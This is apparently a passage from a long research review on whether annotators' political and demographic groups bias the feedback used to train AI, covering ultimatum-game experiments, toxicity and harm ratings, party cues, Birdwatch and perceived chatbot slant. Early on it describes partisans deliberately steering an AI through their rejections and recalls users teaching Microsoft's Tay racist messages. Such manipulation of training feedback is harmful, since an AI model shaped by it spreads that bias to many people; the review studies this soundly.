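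Training an AI would weaken people's bias if it made them think about rules. An AI that learns to propose splits will make offers to all sorts of people, and it needs to learn that $3 is too little. That lesson is the same whoever made the offer, so a participant who wants to teach it has a reason to reject $3 from a friend, which they might otherwise have accepted. Anyone who felt observed and was embarrassed by their partisanship would also show less bias. But people are embarrassed by their harshness only if they see it as a fault, and in the nastiness game many of those who left an opponent with nothing thought that they should do so.

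If people are stricter when training an AI mostly because they react quickly to a bad offer, their partisan bias should stay about the same. Training would make them act on that reaction more often, but the partner's party would matter as much as before. The 2025 experiments lend this some support.

Training could strengthen the bias in two ways. First, people may use it deliberately. Rejecting an opponent's offer costs that opponent some money, but if the rejection also trains an AI, it may affect how the AI behaves towards many people, which a committed partisan may like. Treiman and colleagues recall that in 2016 Twitter users purposely taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and anti-Semitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Second, training could strengthen the bias without anyone intending it. In the 2023 experiments, training made people more sensitive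 to the size of the offer. If $3 from an opponent feels like a worse offer than $3 from an ally, this added sensitivity will make people react more strongly to the opponent's offer.

Whether people change their judgements depends largely on what they think the AI can see. If it sees the amounts offered but not the political parties involved, a Democrat who rejects a Republican's $3 teaches it only that $3 is too little, so partisans gain nothing by treating offers differently by party. If it also sees the parties, the same Democrat can try to teach it that Republicans deserve less or make bad offers. Annotators are seldom told what the AI sees.

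To settle whether training an AI strengthens party bias, an experiment could vary whether responders are training an AI, whether the proposer shares their party, and whether the offer is fair. Researchers would randomly assign people to train an AI or not. Each person would then respond to the same offers from both parties, with the party labels assigned at random. Researchers would measure the gap between own-party and other-party acceptance in each group, then subtract the gap among people who are not training an AI from the gap among people who are. A positive difference for unfair offers would mean that training strengthens the bias. The fair offers serve as a check, because people who also reject $5 from the other party are objecting to the proposer rather than the split.

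Such an experiment would need more people than the earlier ones. If individual gaps had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, it would need about 560 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. The 2023 conditions had 101 to 127 people each. Very low offers would be of little use, because nearly everyone rejects $1, which leaves little room for party to matter. Participants would also have to read the information about training, given what happened in *Opting In?*, and half of them should be told that the AI sees the parties.

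Varying how much each person's choices count in training an algorithm, as Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) did in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, would also help show whether partisans are trying to influence an AI or just reacting to an offer. Only those trying to influence it should become more selective when their own choices count for more.

### When the partner is an AI

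Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers are judging an AI, so it matters whether people treat AI as a kind of out-group. The evidence is mixed. Most of the older ultimatum game studies that Treiman and colleagues review found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person, though one found the reverse. Treiman's team found no difference in their own experiments, and they suspect that a partner shown as an outline on a screen was too anonymous to make anyone angry. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that in all five games they tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United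 States, and only the Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans.

In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, groups of three bargained over 12 points for ten rounds, and any two players could close a deal without the third. The points lost value every second, so delay hurt everyone. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were people, and none knew their own label. Any difference in how players treated "humans" and "AIs" must therefore come from the labels rather than from how an AI bargained.

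In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.73 a round and players labelled "Human" £0.88, a difference of about 18%. "AI" players were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds and "Human" players in 88.2%, but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms within the deals. The gap began with the opening offers, as "Human" players facing one opponent of each kind first offered the "Human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. It narrowed little over ten rounds with the same partners.

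Half the groups read that an "AI" player might be deciding on behalf of a person. There was little sign that this narrowed the gap, even though it meant a real person could lose the money. The gap was £0.15 in those groups and £0.16 in the others, although the researchers could not quite rule out a small effect.

The experiment shows a target effect, but it can't establish in-group bias with humans as the in-group, because every player was human and believed they were human. It is like having only one row of the earlier table of Democrats and Republicans, so it can't show whether judges who were not human would have favoured the other side. It also doesn't show that people thought less of the "AI" players, since they may have offered less because they expected a machine to settle for less. About a third of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and the researchers do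 not report whether they dropped out equally under both labels.

These results may differ from those of the ultimatum experiments because the players had different roles. Treiman's participants only responded to offers, while these players also made them. Earlier work on human groups has also found favouritism in what people give but not in what they accept. The visibility of each player's conduct may matter too. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) gave participants only anonymous, combined feedback on their group, and found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the "AI" label did not.

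None of these studies gave the AI a party or a team. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) came close in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. Their 500 participants estimated numbers of dots, then divided resources with humans or AI agents who had supposedly made the same estimate or a different one. Participants discriminated against AI and humans in much the same way, and agreement about the dots mattered more than whether the recipient was human. Even a trivial similarity can therefore lead people to treat an AI better, which makes it more plausible that a shared party would too.

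*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026), a trial registered in January, tests this by having participants act as employers who divide tasks between two workers. One worker is always a human from the employer's own group, and the other is a human or an AI from either group. Over 22 rounds in each pairing, the researchers vary how much each worker earns for the employer to measure how much profit people will give up to favour their own group. One study of 300 people uses American political parties as the groups, and another of the same size uses preferences for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The trial is due to close at the end of December 2026, and the registry lists no results yet.

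The "Democrat AI" and "Republican AI" in the trial are real models, which the researchers picked because an earlier study had rated them as leaning furthest towards each party. Even the most Republican model in a set may not be very Republican, so a weak preference between the two would be hard to interpret. A strong preference would suggest that people extend party loyalty to machines. But the employers will be assigning work, not teaching the AI, so experiments like *Partisan by proxy* are needed to establish whether a Democrat trains a "Republican" model differently from a "Democratic" one.

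## How much do judgements depend on the annotator's own group?

Unlike players in the ultimatum game, annotators often can't see which side the other person is on, and much of what they label has no obvious side. Their own group may still matter if its members tend to be stricter or more lenient than other people. To measure this annotator effect, researchers compare the labels that people from different groups give the same items. They usually find a difference. It tends to be small compared with the disagreement within each group, but it can be large when the items touch on something the groups already disagree about.

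### Who finds a post toxic?

Much of the later work builds on *Annotators with Attitudes*, a study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021). The researchers asked Americans how offensive and how racist they found social media posts, and deliberately didn't define either word. Some posts expressed prejudice against Black people, some contained swearwords, and some were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans that people and software often mistake for abuse.

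In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. The second was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Participants in both studies also answered questions about their beliefs, including some from a standard scale of racist attitudes.

In the 15-post study, conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did. The correlation was −0.44, so political leaning accounted for about 19% of the variation in annotators' average ratings of these posts. Annotators' racist attitudes predicted the ratings better (−0.57, or about 33%). Black annotators found the same posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. In the 571-post study, the link with racist attitudes remained but was weaker,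 and political leaning had no significant effect on ratings of anti-Black posts.

Posts in African American English produced the opposite pattern. In the 15-post study, conservatives were slightly more likely to rate them as racist, but the correlation (0.08) was not quite significant. The 571-post study provides stronger evidence, as conservatives rated these posts as both more offensive and more racist. However, some of the posts in that study also contained swearwords or slurs, and conservatives in the 15-post study rated ordinary swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). Conservatives in the larger study may therefore have been reacting partly to the vulgarity rather than the dialect.

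Sap and colleagues found no significant difference in either study between Black and white annotators' ratings of how toxic African American English was, though they had expected white annotators to rate it as more toxic. In the 15-post study, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.23 either way because only about 83 participants were Black. This rules out a large difference, but not one of 0.30, the gap found for anti-Black posts.

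So conservatives were more lenient than liberals about one kind of post and stricter about the other two. Averaging each annotator's ratings over all the posts would partly cancel these differences, as in the invented table of offers from Democrats and Republicans.

### Climate news, LGBTQ+ news and chatbots

Sap's annotators gave their own opinion of a post. There should be less room for opinion when the task is to say what a text means. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) had 398 people judge whether statements from news articles agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral towards the claim that global warming is a serious concern. Each of the 2,050 statements received eight labels. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree".

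Luo and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect, reasoning that people who doubt the danger are quicker to see a statement as exaggerating it. They were surprised to find that women were also 1.04 times as likely to choose "agree", though the sample had relatively few women. Both effects are statistically clear but too small to matter for most statements.

A more recent study, *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025), compared politics with sexual orientation. The researchers collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. A Democrat, a Republican and an independent each labelled every comment as positive towards LGBTQ+ people, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Democrats and independents agreed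 most, at 0.48. Agreement was 0.41 between Republicans and Democrats, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents.

Of the 375 annotators, 98 described themselves as LGBTQ+. Their agreement with the other annotators was 0.45, higher than the agreement between Republicans and either of the other political groups. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that politics divided the annotators more than sexual orientation did, even on this subject. The figures support this, but the differences are modest. Each comment also had only one Republican annotator, so the study can't show how often two Republicans would have agreed. Republicans' lower agreement with the other groups may reflect a distinct view that they shared, or labels that varied more from person to person.

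Researchers have also begun to collect judgements of chatbots that allow such comparisons. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides safety ratings of conversations, each rated by many people, along with the raters' race, age and gender. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots. It found that race, gender and age affected the ratings in combination, as did the severity of the harm. For example, education affected ratings among Indigenous raters in a way it did not among others, which an average for all Indigenous raters or all graduates would miss.

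### How much of the variation group explains

A statistically significant difference between groups may still be tiny, so researchers also measure how much of the variation in ratings group membership explains, usually with a multilevel model. Suppose a 60-year-old Republican gives a comment 4 out of 5 for offensiveness. The model starts from the average of all ratings. It then adds an adjustment for the comment, which everyone may find more offensive than most, and one for the annotator, who may be strict about everything. It also adds an adjustment shared by all Republicans and another shared by everyone of that age. The model leaves the rest of the rating unexplained.

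Adjusting for the individual annotator matters a great deal, though it is easy to leave out. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between the annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variation, and item difficulty accounted for 7.3%. If one of the three had been a Republican and the other two Democrats, that person's rating habits could have looked like a party difference in an analysis without this adjustment.

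Something similar may have happened with POPQUORN, a larger and widely used collection of 45,000 annotations from almost 1,500 people on four tasks. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced it, concludes that an annotator's background influences their decisions. That analysis adjusted for differences between items but not between individual annotators. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the offensiveness ratings, adjusting for both, and found that none of the annotators' demographic traits had a reliable effect on its own.

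An analysis that treats all 13,036 offensiveness ratings as independent will produce too many significant effects, because the ratings came from only 262 people, about 50 from each. Fifty ratings from one strict woman provide much less evidence about women than one rating from each of fifty women. If differences between individuals accounted for a fifth of the variation, the 13,036 ratings would provide about as much evidence about a group difference as 1,200 independent ones.

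Maurer and colleagues' method might miss some real effects, because it tests thousands of possible influences at once and pushes small or uncertain ones towards zero. It still found that some traits mattered for particular kinds of text or in combination. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings of the POPQUORN comments more than younger annotators' ratings. In a separate collection of hate speech ratings, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Neither age nor ideology had a reliable effect there on its own.

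In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much annotators' recorded traits explained the variation in their judgements on ten tasks. For comparison, they did the same for Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. The table shows some of their results.

| What people judged or chose | Traits recorded | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
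| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Toxicity of tweets (Sap and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% |
| Irony of online posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% |
| Vote for president | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% |

Group traits can therefore predict some choices very well, but not toxicity ratings. Across the annotation tasks, the annotators' traits and the text together left between 25% and 70% of the variation unexplained. Hu and Collier did not account for traits that work in combination, so their figures may somewhat understate the full effect of group membership.

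In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. Liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings than conservatives, the reverse of the pattern for anti-Black posts.

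These percentages depend heavily on which items researchers choose. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error together. A collection with many blatantly sexist tweets and many innocent ones will produce a figure like this even if men and women disagree sharply about the few tweets in between. Li and colleagues make a related point about their 2.3% figure, explaining that most of the variation came from the requests, so annotators' traits could never have explained much of it.

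### Predicting one annotator

If group explains so little, knowing an annotator's group should do little to help predict that person's labels. Assuming otherwise is an example of the ecological fallacy, treating what is true of a group on average as true of each member.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict their toxicity labels, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans. They trained a model with a separate component for each annotator, then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups or no groups. For women's labels, the accuracy score was between 62.2 and 62.4 out of 100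 in all three versions.

This test made it hard for group membership to improve the model's predictions, because the model had already been trained on about 20 of each person's own labels. When those labels showed that someone was strict, knowing she was a woman added little. Group membership should matter more for people whose labels were not in the training data.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict how individual annotators rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. For annotators who appeared in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, while adding an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, the demographic information gave almost no improvement over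 the text alone.

The small improvement for familiar annotators came mostly from people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the data shared, so it had little to do with groups. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to predict her ratings from her earlier ones.

These two studies don't show how much judgements depend on annotators' politics, because neither included party or ideology, which in Sap's work predicted some ratings better than race did. The 2025 study also cites a contrary result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic information improved predictions and identification numbers did not. The kind of text may explain some of the difference. Orlikowski's 2023 team used comments with a broad range of toxic content, and expected group membership to improve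 predictions more when the comments are about the annotators' own groups.

### Small gaps and close decisions

A group difference too small to help predict individuals' labels can still change the outcome when a developer combines many labels. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call a certain comment toxic. If half the annotators come from each group, group explains just 1% of the variation in their labels for this comment. But developers often keep only the majority label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel from each group would call this comment toxic, and how often it would do so for a more clear-cut comment with the same 10-point gap.

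| Comment | Group | One annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | A | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| Close | B | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| Clear | A | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Clear | B | 85% | 97% | Over 99% |

Which group supplies the panel hardly affects the judgement of the clear comment. It affects the judgement of the borderline comment more as the panel grows, because averaging removes the differences between individuals and leaves the difference between the groups. A developer who hires more annotators from group A will measure more reliably what group A thinks.

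The ecological fallacy is therefore a good reason not to guess from group averages how a particular Republican will label a comment, but it doesn't rule out using them to estimate what would change if a company replaced its Democratic annotators with Republicans. The replacement would matter more if many items had close votes. In the collection of comments on LGBTQ+ news, the Democrat, the Republican and the independent each chose a different label for 11.3% of comments, so those comments had no majority label.

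### Inconsistent annotators

Annotators also disagree with themselves, so some of the disagreement between them is not a difference of opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of identical or very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, but rated a reworded version at 0.

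When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so removing that half would raise the overall average by 6 to 7 points.

The 18.6% figure would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose the PluriHarms requests to include many borderline cases, with 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. When opinion is almost evenly divided, removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. Ghafouri and colleagues decided whom to remove by how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme. By this measure, a very strict annotator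 who rates every request about weapons at 95 is perfectly consistent, while one who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones looks less consistent. This may explain some of the apparent leniency of inconsistent annotators.

Inconsistent answers can make the difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a comment toxic if everyone paid attention. If a quarter of the answers in both groups are effectively coin tosses, the figures become 57.5% and 42.5%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Random error also adds to the total variation, so group identity explains a smaller share of it. Some of the low percentages in Hu and Collier's table may reflect careless ratings as well as weak group effects.

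Random ratings can also make groups look different when their opinions are the same. Suppose two groups agree that a dangerous request deserves a harm rating of 80 and a mild one deserves 20, but 10% of the first group's ratings are random, compared with 30% of the second's. Random ratings on this scale average 50, so the dangerous request will average 77 in the first group and 71 in the second, which makes the second group look more lenient. The mild request will average 23 and 29, which makes the second group look stricter. Researchers can check for this pattern, since a group that is really more lenient should give lower ratings to both requests.

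Carelessness probably doesn't explain the group differences in PluriHarms, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The risk is greater when groups work under different conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful work could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging would not remove the error. They have not yet tested this. If they are right, and a company's annotators in one country work longer shifts than those in another, differences between the two countries' ratings would partly reflect tiredness.

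Chance can produce group differences when there are few annotators. PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings but only 100 annotators, and the model that linked their traits to their ratings did not account for differences between individual annotators. Ten meaningless traits, such as the last digit of a phone number, should explain about 10% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation in ratings, the meaningless traits would explain 2% of the total, close to the 2.3% that Li and colleagues found for real traits.

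Maurer and colleagues checked how reliable such findings are in a much larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from several countries had rated the toxicity of online comments. They divided the annotators at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, Egyptian annotators responded differently to abusive words in only one of the halves.

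## Do annotators judge the same content differently when they know whose it is?

Most of the annotators in those studies didn't know who had written the comment or request they read. When researchers change only what annotators know about a text's source, the labels often change, especially if the text has more than one plausible reading. The evidence that this change depends on the annotator's own group is weaker. For human sources, the best evidence comes from observing partisans on Twitter, where nobody assigned the sources at random.

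### Party labels on election manifestos

Political scientists hire annotators, called coders, to turn election manifestos into data about where parties stand. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether coders read a statement differently when they think they know which party it came from. They gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration from real manifestos. They randomly labeled each statement as coming from the Greens, a mainstream party or the populist radical right, or left it unlabeled.

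Coders were more likely to classify a statement as pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' label. The labels of the mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties made no detectable difference. According to the abstract, coders were *less* likely to call a statement anti-immigration when they thought it came from the populist radical right party. This is odd, because coders who relied on the party's reputation should have been more likely to do so. Perhaps they compared the statement with what they expected from the radical right, so an ordinary demand for border controls seemed mild. Or the abstract may contain a wording error.

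Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders use party labels as a shortcut when a statement is ambiguous. This may be reasonable. Suppose a coder believes that 80% of the Greens' statements about immigration are favourable, compared with 20% of the radical right's. If a statement's wording gives no clue, the coder's best estimate of the chance that it is favourable is still 80% if it comes from the Greens and 20% if it comes from the radical right. Now suppose the wording is fifty times as likely in a favourable statement as in an unfavourable one. The chance that it is favourable rises to 99.5% for the Greens and 93% for the radical right, so the label makes little difference.

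Researchers code manifestos to find out the parties' positions. If coders fill the gaps with what they already believe about a party, the data will tend to confirm those beliefs, and a party that has quietly changed its position will appear not to have done so. A developer who wants a model to recognise what a sentence means, whoever wrote it, would have the same problem.

Because the party labels were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence of a target effect. It isn't evidence of in-group bias, which would require comparing, say, coders who vote Green with coders who don't, and ten coders are too few for that. With so few coders, individual habits can also affect the results. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer report in their appendix that two of the ten didn't fit the statistical model's assumption that a coder's general leaning shifts every step of the scale equally. Dropping the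 assumption for those two did not change the estimated effects of the labels.

### Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect

Annotators can miss or misread a dialect more easily than a party label. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that in two widely used collections of labelled tweets, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often annotators had called it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether annotators would be more lenient if they knew a tweet's dialect.

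Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 1,351 tweets. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect an AI system predicted for it, and 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five labels in each condition. Workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

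| What workers saw | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All differences from the control group are statistically clear except the one for dialect in the first column. Learning the dialect changed what workers thought other people would find offensive more than it changed their own reactions, as one might expect if the workers were learning about other people's norms.

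About three-quarters of the annotators were White, so the extra information mostly made White annotators more lenient towards people they took to be Black. This is a target effect, and it is the opposite of what in-group favouritism would predict. But Sap and colleagues did not report whether Black and White annotators responded differently, so we can't determine from this experiment how large any in-group bias was.

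The experiment also mixes the effect of knowing the source with the effect of the instructions. In both treatment conditions, the instructions told workers that certain words are "usually less toxic" when a minority speaker uses them. Workers who saw the author's race also got sample answers, in which a Black author's joke about getting his "black ass" beaten at basketball counted as harmless. A conscientious worker would have become more lenient just by following these instructions. To separate the two effects, researchers could give all workers the same explanation of the words and tell only half the workers who wrote each tweet.

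The conditions also used different workers, and the paper doesn't state that they were randomly assigned. The 81 workers who saw the author's race supplied about 83 labels each, so a few unusually tolerant people could have moved the average. Sap and colleagues suggest that some workers may have held back because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. Telling workers that the author is probably Black would make that worry more likely.

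### A word that depends on the speaker

The instructions about minority speakers were there because some groups have reclaimed slurs, which means that members now use among themselves words that outsiders have used as insults. Sap and colleagues give "queer" as one example. Such words can still be offensive when an outsider uses them.

Suppose someone posts a photo of a crowded pub with the words "The queers have taken over again". This is a joke among friends if the poster is gay and runs the pub's weekly quiz, but a complaint about gay people if the poster is a straight stranger who wanted a quiet drink. An annotator who sees only the words cannot tell which it is.

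Now suppose 100 people post this sentence, 70 of them gay people joking and 30 of them straight people complaining. Annotators who see only the text have to treat all 100 posts alike, so the best they can do is call every post harmless and be wrong about 30. Hiring more annotators or fairer ones wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show who is speaking. If the annotators could see who was speaking, and all of them knew how the word works, they could label every post correctly by accepting all the posts by gay people and none of the others. By the definitions used so far, that would be a target effect of 100 points, even though no annotator had done anything wrong.

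But not every annotator will know how the word is used. The invented figures below show how often two groups of annotators might call the post harmless when they can see who wrote it.

| Annotator | Post by a gay person | Post by a straight person |
|---|---|---|
| Gay | 95% | 15% |
| Straight | 40% | 40% |

Acceptance averages 67.5% when annotator and poster belong to the same group and 27.5% when they don't, an in-group bias of 40 points. But the straight annotators treated all posters alike, and the gay annotators may only have been applying a rule about the word that the straight annotators had never learned. If the straight annotators learned the rule and gave the same answers as the gay ones, with 95% acceptance for gay posters and 15% for straight posters, both averages would be 55% and the in-group bias would be zero. The target effect, which is the difference in acceptance between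 gay and straight posters, would grow from 40 points to 80.

So a measured in-group bias can come from loyalty or from knowledge, and we can't tell which from the figures for one post. A researcher could find out by adding a post with an ordinary insult, such as "The idiots have taken over again". If gay annotators are still more lenient towards gay posters, they are favouring their own group. If they treat both posters alike, the earlier gap probably came from knowing how gay people use the word "queer".

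When annotators don't know who is speaking, a tool trained on their judgments can rate harmless text as toxic. Sap and colleagues tested phrases on Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, which was trained on labels from annotators who saw no information about the author. It gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7%, but gave 90% to a greeting with the same meaning that used a reclaimed form of the N-word. Hiding group cues, one proposed remedy for biased feedback, would not have helped those annotators, since they already couldn't see the author.

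Annotators can still misjudge content when they know the speaker's group. A gay man can use "queer" with contempt, and an annotator who relies only on the speaker's identity will miss the contempt. The identity shown may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues' labels came from a system that guessed a tweet's dialect from its words, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with Twitter users' self-reported race. A non-Black user who imitates African American English to mock Black people would tend to get the same label as a Black speaker, so annotators might wrongly treat the tweet with leniency. Workers in the experiment could, however, mark a guess that seemed wrong.

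### Partisans who choose what to check

Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, was Twitter's pilot programme for fact-checking by ordinary users. Users could flag a tweet as misleading, write a note explaining why, and rate other people's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied it in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Martel (2024) summarised this and related work as showing that participants in such systems are more likely to flag posts by supporters of the other party, and to rate a fact-check highly when its author supports their own.

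This pattern fits in-group bias, but Birdwatch users chose what to judge, so they did not all judge the same content. A Democrat who follows mostly Democrats may see a Republican's tweet only when an indignant friend shares it, and such a tweet is likely to be one of the worst. That Democrat could apply the same standard to both parties and still flag more Republicans. Ratings of notes have a similar problem. A Republican's note may well criticise a Democrat's tweet, and a Democrat who rates the note unhelpful might dislike its argument rather than its author.

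Partisan users can still be accurate. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged, and in 86% of cases at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. That standard is lenient. If two fact-checkers each independently called 60% of the tweets misleading, at least one would do so for 84%. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that most of the flags were baseless attacks on opponents.

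Even accurate flags can misrepresent how often each party posts misleading tweets. Suppose that each party posts 100 misleading tweets, and that a group of Democratic users correctly flags 40 of the Republicans' and 10 of the Democrats'. A model trained on these flags will get four times as many examples of misleading tweets from Republicans as from Democrats. If the developer also treats unflagged tweets as accurate, 90 misleading tweets by Democrats and 60 by Republicans will be labeled accurate. Checking only the flagged tweets, as the professional fact-checkers did, would not reveal this imbalance.

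Martel notes that in other studies, crowds of ordinary people have identified misinformation quite accurately. He argues that partisan motives are a particular danger in voluntary systems, where people choose what to check. Paid annotators usually work through items someone else chose, which should limit this kind of bias. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-down is more like a Birdwatch user, because most people leave most answers unrated and we don't know why they rate the ones they do.

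### Does an AI seem to be on a side?

A chatbot belongs to no political party, but its answers may still sound partisan. In a study covered by *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans which way the answers leaned. The 10,007 raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025).

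On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. The target effect was therefore large, and the parties broadly agreed on it, while the annotator effect was smaller. It probably mattered that raters didn't know which company had made each model. They rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, and might have expected something else if they had known the answers came from Musk's company.

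People who notice a slant in an answer don't necessarily dislike the answer for it. A Democrat might prefer an answer because it leans left. The second part of the study comes closer to measuring whether slant affects people's preferences. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, trusted them more and thought them better. However, the neutral answers also differed in content. Asked about the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides. People may have preferred the neutral answers because they were more complete, rather than because they seemed less slanted.

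*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models' apparent politics vary with the instrument researchers use to measure them, so American raters' perceptions shouldn't stand in for every other measure.

To learn whether the AI's apparent side matters in itself, a researcher has to tell people which side it is on without changing the AI itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used almost exactly this design. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view and to be truthful.

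Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups before the conversation. The first saw only a blank waiting screen. The second read that AI systems may be biased in general, despite their designers' efforts. The third read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it towards the other party, so Democrats read about a conservative skew and Republicans about a liberal one. The fourth read the same warning, along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Everyone in this group also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

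On a scale from 0 to 4, participants who saw the blank screen moved an average of 1.20 points towards the economists' view. Those who saw the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The milder party warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The strongest warning also reduced the share who gave up their original belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had almost no effect, so it seems to matter *whom* the AI is biased against.

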